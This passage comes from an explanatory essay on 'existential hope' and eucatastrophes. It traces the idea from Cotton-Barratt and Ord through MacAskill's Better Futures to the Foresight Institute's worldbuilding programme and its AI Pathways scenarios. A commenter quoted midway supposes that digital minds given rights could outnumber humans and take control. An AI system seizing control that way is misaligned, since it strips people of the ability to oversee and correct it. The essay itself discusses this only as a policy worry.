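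Cotton-Barratt thought existential hope was similar to the idea of a trajectory change, but that it was extremely hard to tell when a trajectory change had occurred, because nobody knows what the long-term future will look like. He thought people could judge changes in expected value much better. This is partly right. If humanity escapes from the regime in Example B, its prospects have plainly improved, even though nobody can say what it will do with its freedom. But in less clear cases, anyone who thinks expected value has risen must still have some view about which long-term futures have become more likely.

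The concepts also differ in scope, since a eucatastrophe has to be large and good, while a trajectory change can be small or bad. Beckstead counts the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin as a minor trajectory change. He counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme one, so his category covers much of the work on existential risk. A later forum post, *Past and future trajectory changes*, narrows the term to improvements that are extremely long-lasting, morally significant and not inevitable, and that come about in some way other than preventing existential catastrophe. Under this definition, the arrival of a government whose only benefit was to lower existential risk would not be a trajectory change, but it could still be a eucatastrophe.

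Beckstead doubts that people can plan small trajectory changes in detail. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus, for example. He recommends indirect measures, such as better education, better political systems and the spread of humanitarian values. These are close to Cotton-Barratt's examples of raising hope. Ord later wrote in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if humanity's values become fixed at some stage, improving them beforehand might mean that better values guide people for millions of years.

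### Settling for safety

Pursuing the best possible future might be dangerous if people disagree about what it is. One LessWrong commenter argued in 2015 that the main chance to influence the future would come with the creation of AI, and that people should then cooperate and "satisfice" (settle for a good enough result). The commenter equated this with reducing existential risk and contrasted it with everyone trying to create "personal eucatastrophes".

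Invented numbers can illustrate the worry. Two factions each value the future at 100 if their own vision prevails, 10 if the other's does, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. A contest with even odds is worth 55 to each of them. If the contest also carries a 20 percent chance of extinction, it is worth only 44, and both would do better with a safe compromise worth 50. Almost everyone has a reason to avoid extinction, but one faction may see the other's eucatastrophe as a defeat.

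The reply in the thread agreed that the main point of leverage was whether there would be a long future at all, but warned that focusing on risks might draw too much attention to strategies that address them directly, when it would be better to aim for "a positive intermediate state".

Cotton-Barratt later developed a similar idea in *Beyond Maxipok*. "Maxipok" is Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, which he defines as one that avoids existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt observes that most effects of present actions become impossible to foresee within about a thousand years, and perhaps much sooner. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. He proposes that "good reflective governance" may be another, meaning decision-making good enough to correct its own mistakes and to hand the future on to a process at least as good. He expects nearly all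 great futures to pass through such a state because they require many correct decisions, which chance alone would not produce.

If so, entering that state would be a eucatastrophe, provided humanity had been unlikely to reach it. The proposal also partly answers the commenter, because factions could agree on a way of making decisions without first agreeing on a vision. They could still get the process wrong, and Cotton-Barratt notes that a thoughtful dictatorship that misses what is valuable could be just as stable. He therefore advises against trying to reach good reflective governance within the time people can make specific plans for, usually less than twenty years. In the meantime he favours truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity across society, and more research on what good reflective governance would require.

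### Can anyone bring a eucatastrophe about?

Even a very large possible gain is no reason to act if nobody can make it more likely. Greaves leaves open whether people could make any plausible eucatastrophe more likely, and what resources that would take.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues for working on the upside. He treats the value of the future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a percentage of the best feasible future. He thinks Surviving is above 80 percent and Flourishing is below 10 percent.

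If the chance of survival is exactly 80 percent and Flourishing is exactly 10 percent, expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 percent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of a quarter. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80 percent, a tenfold increase. In MacAskill's terms, the gains are 2 and 72 percentage points, so the second problem is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

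MacAskill makes this basic case without using the language of existential hope. Under the 2015 definition, complete success on Flourishing would be a eucatastrophe, but certain survival would not. However, complete success may take more than one event, so there may be no single eucatastrophe to aim for. In one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, which could include the treatment of digital minds and the allocation of resources in space. If there were ten factors, each at 80 percent, the future would be about 11 percent as good as the best one. Perfecting one factor would raise the future's value by only a quarter, the same proportion as making survival certain.

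MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that Flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as Surviving. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power and giving advanced AI good, reflective values. He wants to reach "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those are. He thinks existential risk would probably be very low in such a state, so trying to reach it would serve both aims, as raising the chance of S does in Greaves's model.

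Critics have questioned whether anyone can predict the effects of such work. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, accepts that events this century may have lasting effects but finds no evidence that people can foresee whether those effects will raise expected value. For instance, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligent AI could later help write. The post also objects that the model of many factors leaves out futures worse than nothing. Increasing humanity's power could do harm if, for example, it led to suffering wildlife being spread across the universe.

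A commenter under MacAskill's announcement, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, supported him on the grounds that the future could be bad. Survival is good only if what follows is good, the commenter argued, so promoting flourishing is the safer aim. Another replied that few measures reliably promote flourishing, and that preventing extinction often seems among the most reliable. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from harm, but they could soon outnumber humans and take control. MacAskill agreed with the first commenter's main point and accepted that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might be unreliable.

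His argument also depends on survival being likely, as he acknowledges. If the chance of survival were only 10 percent, with Flourishing still at 10 percent, expected value would be 1. Raising either to 100 percent would increase expected value to 10, so the two problems would be equally large, and making survival certain would itself be a eucatastrophe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that if existential risk is especially high in the next few years, it makes sense to reduce it first and turn to flourishing once the danger is lower.

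## How advocates of positive futures took up the term

MacAskill argues for improving the future but does not call this existential hope. Many people who use the phrase promote positive visions of the future, and they usually use it to mean an outlook or a programme of work, not the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

Allison Duettmann launched the website existentialhope.com in 2018. She worked at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has supported nanotechnology and other emerging technologies since 1986. Moore (2018), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, reports that the site took its name from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper. Its 24 pages collected readings on subjects from AI to economics. The page "Existential Angst & Existential Hope" listed Nietzsche, Sartre and other writers on meaninglessness, along with works that challenge such pessimism or help people cope with it.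 One of the paper's first readers had warned that the term would make people think of existentialism, and Duettmann made that connection on purpose. She wanted people to turn from fatalism to "intelligent optimism". On the site, existential hope is an outlook people can adopt, and its opposite is despair. But the site also had a page on existential risks and the organisations working against them.

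The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, took up the phrase in December 2018 with *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, a year-end podcast with six guests. The host, Ariel Conn, said that the institute works on existential risks because its staff are confident that a great future lies beyond those risks. The institute returned to the theme at the end of 2019.

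### Hope, optimism and probability

*Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018) quotes Sandberg, one of the six guests, as saying that "maybe the future is grander than we expect" and that humanity may have chances it has never seen. This is close to the 2015 sense because it concerns how the future might go, regardless of how anyone feels about it. But in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, which Sandberg wrote the same month, he calls hope a mental state and turns to Jayne Waterworth's *A Philosophical Analysis of Hope* for an account of it.

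According to Waterworth, people hope for something if they think it possible but uncertain, desire it, want that desire to be satisfied, and take an anticipatory stance towards it. None of these conditions sets a minimum probability. Sandberg says he might have "probability hope" that humanity will fix climate change, because people have some idea of how it could happen, but only "possibility hope" that humanity will one day resurrect the dead, because nobody knows where to begin. He thinks hope for an existential eucatastrophe can be probability hope, because people have some influence over the future, no law of nature seems to doom them, and they have greatly improved their situation before.

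Optimism differs from hope because an optimist thinks good things are likely. A hopeful person can expect most things to go badly and still hope that something will get humanity through.

The regime in Example B shows how these ideas differ. Someone who knows the chance of escape is 1 in 100 has no grounds for optimism but can still hope in Waterworth's sense. If all the regime's subjects despair, the chance of escape stays the same unless despair changes what they do.

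The phrase also suggests the attitude to many people who haven't seen the definition. The anthropologist Beth Singler paired it with "existential despair" in the title of a 2019 article in the journal *Zygon* about AI apocalypticism and transhumanism. Richard Fisher used the phrase in a 2023 essay, and the band Muse used it in 2026. SJ Beard, whose book *Existential Hope* came out in 2025, has worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Cotton-Barratt once cited as an example of an organisation that raises existential hope.

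### The Foresight Institute's programme

By 2021 the Foresight Institute had an Existential Hope group, an online community of scientists, artists, activists and others that met monthly. Ord and Duettmann gave the opening talks of its 2021 programme on 25 February. The institute introduced Ord as a co-author of the paper behind the concept, but his talk was about *The Precipice* and the risks to humanity's future. Duettmann's talk, subtitled "Coordinating Towards Flourishing Futures", was about existential hope.

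Beatrice Erkers, who now runs the programme and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as elte, called the website "long dormant" in January 2022 and described a plan to rebuild it. The title of her post, *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope* (elte, 2022), already treats existential hope as a feeling.

Foresight Institute's *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* quotes the 2015 definition of an existential eucatastrophe word for word, but also explains "eucatastrophe" as "good surprise". The two meanings differ because a surprise depends on what people expected, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord used objective probabilities. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the institute worried that "eucatastrophe" sounded too much like "catastrophe", and it offered 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a better word.

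A second bounty of the same size was for a story about the day a dog comes back to life after cryopreservation, or storage at very low temperature. Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the institute, had suggested that such an event would inspire existential hope. Under the 2015 definition, the revival would be a eucatastrophe only if it greatly improved humanity's prospects, which seems unlikely. But it could easily inspire hope in the other sense, by convincing people that something they had thought impossible could be done.

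On 27 February 2023 the institute held a workshop in San Francisco, with Ord and Robin Hanson among the speakers. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) says that one aim was to better understand the term "existential hope" and to ask why people had neglected such ideas. The workshop produced six short scenarios. In "Good Singularity", technology advances at the best possible rate and always in line with human values. Signs of progress after ten years include fewer wars and higher approval ratings for the US Congress. In "Flying Cows", clean energy is unlimited and electric bicycles can fly. In "Epistemic Revolution", AI lets people learn much faster and resolve conflicts better, provided that a small group does not end up controlling it.

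These sketches describe good worlds without estimating how likely they are or what would happen otherwise. Both estimates are needed to judge whether reaching such a world would be a eucatastrophe. The workshop was instead meant to help participants clarify what they wanted.

The programme now defines existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives, according to Foresight Institute's *What if the future could actually be good?*. This brings in human agency, which the 2015 definition does not require. The origin of life, for example, fits the 2015 definition, although nobody brought it about or believed in it beforehand.

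Foresight Institute's page for its Existential Hope programme describes a podcast on which experts say what a positive future looks like to them, and a scheme that supports seven early-career fellows each year. One of the fellows is Fin Moorhouse, who wrote with MacAskill about the many factors that may determine the value of the future.

### Imagining futures with AI

Much of the programme's recent work uses worldbuilding, the invention of a detailed and consistent world. The entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey, another guest on the 2018 podcast, traced the practice to fiction and gave Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* as an example. She thought groups could use it to explore how they wanted society to develop. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 for plausible and attractive futures that include strong AI.

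The two institutes then made a free online course together. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* dates it to February 2025 and says that students design their own scenarios for 2035. They also learn backcasting, which means working backwards from a desired future to the steps that would lead there. The guest lecturers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, on leading AI companies, and the economist Anton Korinek on AI's economic effects. Announcing the course in a forum post, *elteerkers's Quick takes*, elte admitted that it probably offered no new ideas to readers who already knew about AI risk. The course was meant to bring in newcomers, especially people outside technical fields.

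In August 2025, the Foresight Institute published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios for the period to 2035 written by Linda Petrini and Erkers. The institute says in its launch post that they interviewed experts and revised the text over several rounds of comments. Cotton-Barratt contributed to one of the scenarios. The institute presents both as plausible under certain conditions, and its *Two new AI futures mapped out* adds that they are "not predictions or endorsements".

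In the first scenario in Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, called Tool AI, developers build powerful, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The scenario assumes that such systems could bring many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a contributor to the scenario, defines the idea more exactly in his essay *Keep The Future Human* by distinguishing three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, while the Go-playing system AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he would ban building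 any system that fully combines all three.

The scenario therefore depends on the technical assumption that AI can deliver most of the benefits without full autonomy and generality, and the political assumption that the people able to build AGI will choose not to.

The Tool AI report says that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised a commenter on the launch post, because only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents in a survey the commenter ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, though that option implied a permanent ban. A project member replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would give society time to adapt while leaving it free to develop AGI later.

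Most of an interim stage's value has to come from what follows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 100 and a bad one nothing. The chance of a good future is 50 percent if society goes straight to AGI and 70 percent if it spends some years with Tool AI first. If the chance of a Tool AI stage is 10 percent, the expected value is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52. Securing that stage would raise the expected value to 70, a gain of about a third. This is well worth having, but too small to be a eucatastrophe even if doubling the expected value is enough.

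The second scenario is called d/acc, for decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential acceleration. "Differential" here means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In this scenario, many groups coordinate from the bottom up, using systems that protect privacy and can withstand shocks. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was among the contributors. The institute says the idea had often been abstract, so the scenario describes it in more detail. For example, local electricity networks earn money by trading with the main grid and can disconnect from it during a blackout. Local farms supplement large-scale agriculture, and scientists split their careers between universities, open-source projects, prediction markets and business.

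Another commenter on the launch post went through these details and argued that batteries are far too expensive to store several days' electricity, that growing food in containers under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise. The commenter accepted the scenario's own warning that rich communities could afford backup systems that poor ones could not. The objections concern particular technologies more than the general idea, but nobody could have raised them against d/acc as a slogan, which is a point in favour of writing scenarios.

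The two pathways may also be hard to combine. Keeping AI at the level of tools requires every capable developer to stay below a limit, which seems to need a strong central authority to enforce. But decentralisation spreads out the power to build things, including the systems the limit is supposed to prevent. In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers discussed the trade-offs of decentralisation and possible ways to combine the pathways.

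*AI Pathways* comes closest to the 2015 sense of existential hope in its questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about milestones in each scenario. Forecasters can answer them until 2030, and the institute offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. The answers are probabilities, as existential hope originally was, but deriving existential hope from them would also require estimating how much each milestone would raise expected value.

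In May 2026 the programme's newsletter, Existential Hope, announced a $10,000 challenge to map "AI futures worth building", open to students and beginners until the end of June. The judging criteria were imagination, coherence, hopefulness and "ambition grounded in reality", which the newsletter explains as staying close enough to the present for a reader to trace a path to the imagined future. This last criterion is the most relevant to existential hope in the 2015 sense, though a future that meets it could still be very unlikely.

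### Do visions of a good future help?

Conn reports that Duettmann justified this work by arguing that many projects identify threats to humanity but very few offer guidance on what to do about the future beyond them. She wanted her website to create common knowledge of both dangers and opportunities so that people could coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Foresight Institute's *2023 Existential Hope Day* adds that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine".

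The premise that threats get most of the attention is plausible for fiction and for research on existential risk. Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* lists familiar dystopian reference points, such as *1984*, *Black Mirror* and the paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips), and asks where the equally compelling positive ones are. A list of examples cannot show how attention divides overall, and the AI industry is a large exception. *Positive visions for AI*, a forum post sympathetic to the advocates, recalls that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". According to the post, such talk later faded, partly because people working on policy avoided mentioning benefits that sounded like science fiction, so as not to look weird. If so, publicising ambitious visions could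 make advocates somewhat less credible to the officials they hope to influence.

The claim that few people say what to aim for is weaker than it was. In 2018 there was already enough material to fill 24 pages of Duettmann's site, and in April 2026 the programme published an analysis of more than 100 conversations and essays on positive futures. Many visions now exist, but there may still be none that many people share.

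People can also create things they have not imagined, contrary to the slogan. Nobody planned the industrial revolution, one of Greaves's candidates for a past eucatastrophe. Sandberg said on the 2018 podcast that the real existential hope lay in "wonderful surprises". A detailed vision might make people slower to notice an opportunity that does not fit it. The slogan is more reasonable for something like an international treaty, which requires people to agree on terms in advance.

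The most important argument is about coordination. Suppose that each of two organisations can continue its own work, which is worth 3 to it, or join a common project. The project is worth 10 to each if both join, and nothing to one that joins alone. An organisation should join if it thinks the other is more than 30 percent likely to join, because a 30 percent chance of 10 is worth 3. If both think the chance is lower than that, neither will join, even though both would gain from the project. A shared vision could solve this problem by giving each a reason to expect the other to join.

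This works only if both have the same project in mind, but the programme deliberately offers many visions. The 2023 workshop produced six, and *AI Pathways* has two. Dempsey praised worldbuilding because it does not impose "a single monolithic narrative". Variety helps prevent one group's vision from prevailing to the detriment of everyone else, but it gives people less reason to expect others to choose the same goal. Advocates could reply that the scenarios share features, such as clean energy and AI that serves human values, and that people can coordinate on those.

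One of the workshop's scenarios, "Paretotopia", is meant to avoid conflict by describing a "Pareto-optimal" world in which everyone benefits. But Pareto-optimality means only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which can be true even when one faction owns everything. The important part of the scenario is that everyone benefits, and rival factions might still fight over how much each gets.

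Two of the podcast's examples suggest that agreement on a goal is often not enough. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that humanity already has the technology to eliminate poverty but steers it so that people still starve. Aguirre thought that the way to solve global warming was fairly clear, but that people seemed unable to plan over decades. He was more hopeful that a cheap, powerful battery would make the problem easier. Most people can already picture a world without hunger or dangerous warming. The main obstacles are cost and conflicting interests, which a more vivid picture would not change.

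A hopeful attitude might still raise the chance of a good outcome by making people try harder, which would connect the newer sense of existential hope to the original one. Marc Canal of the McKinsey Global Institute made a strong version of this claim in February 2026 on Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*. He thinks that with growth similar to that of the past twenty years, even the poorest country could be as rich by 2100 as Switzerland is today. In his view, this depends more on a collective belief in progress than on resources.

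Sandberg's blog post gives some evidence about individuals. The psychologist C. R. Snyder treats hope as a disposition that combines a sense that one can achieve one's goals with an ability to find ways to reach them. In students, this disposition predicts academic achievement even after allowing for intelligence, personality and earlier results. Among law students, hope predicted achievement but optimism did not. These are correlations, and they concern goals that depend largely on a student's own effort. One person's effort makes far less difference to the future of civilisation, and reading a scenario would not necessarily produce a disposition that some students already have.

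Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* newsletter has more than 17,000 subscribers, according to its front page. This measures the programme's reach, but the programme could have many readers and still have no effect on coordination. A better test would be to compare groups that had taken the worldbuilding course with similar groups that had not, and see which found it easier to agree on a common plan and carry it out.
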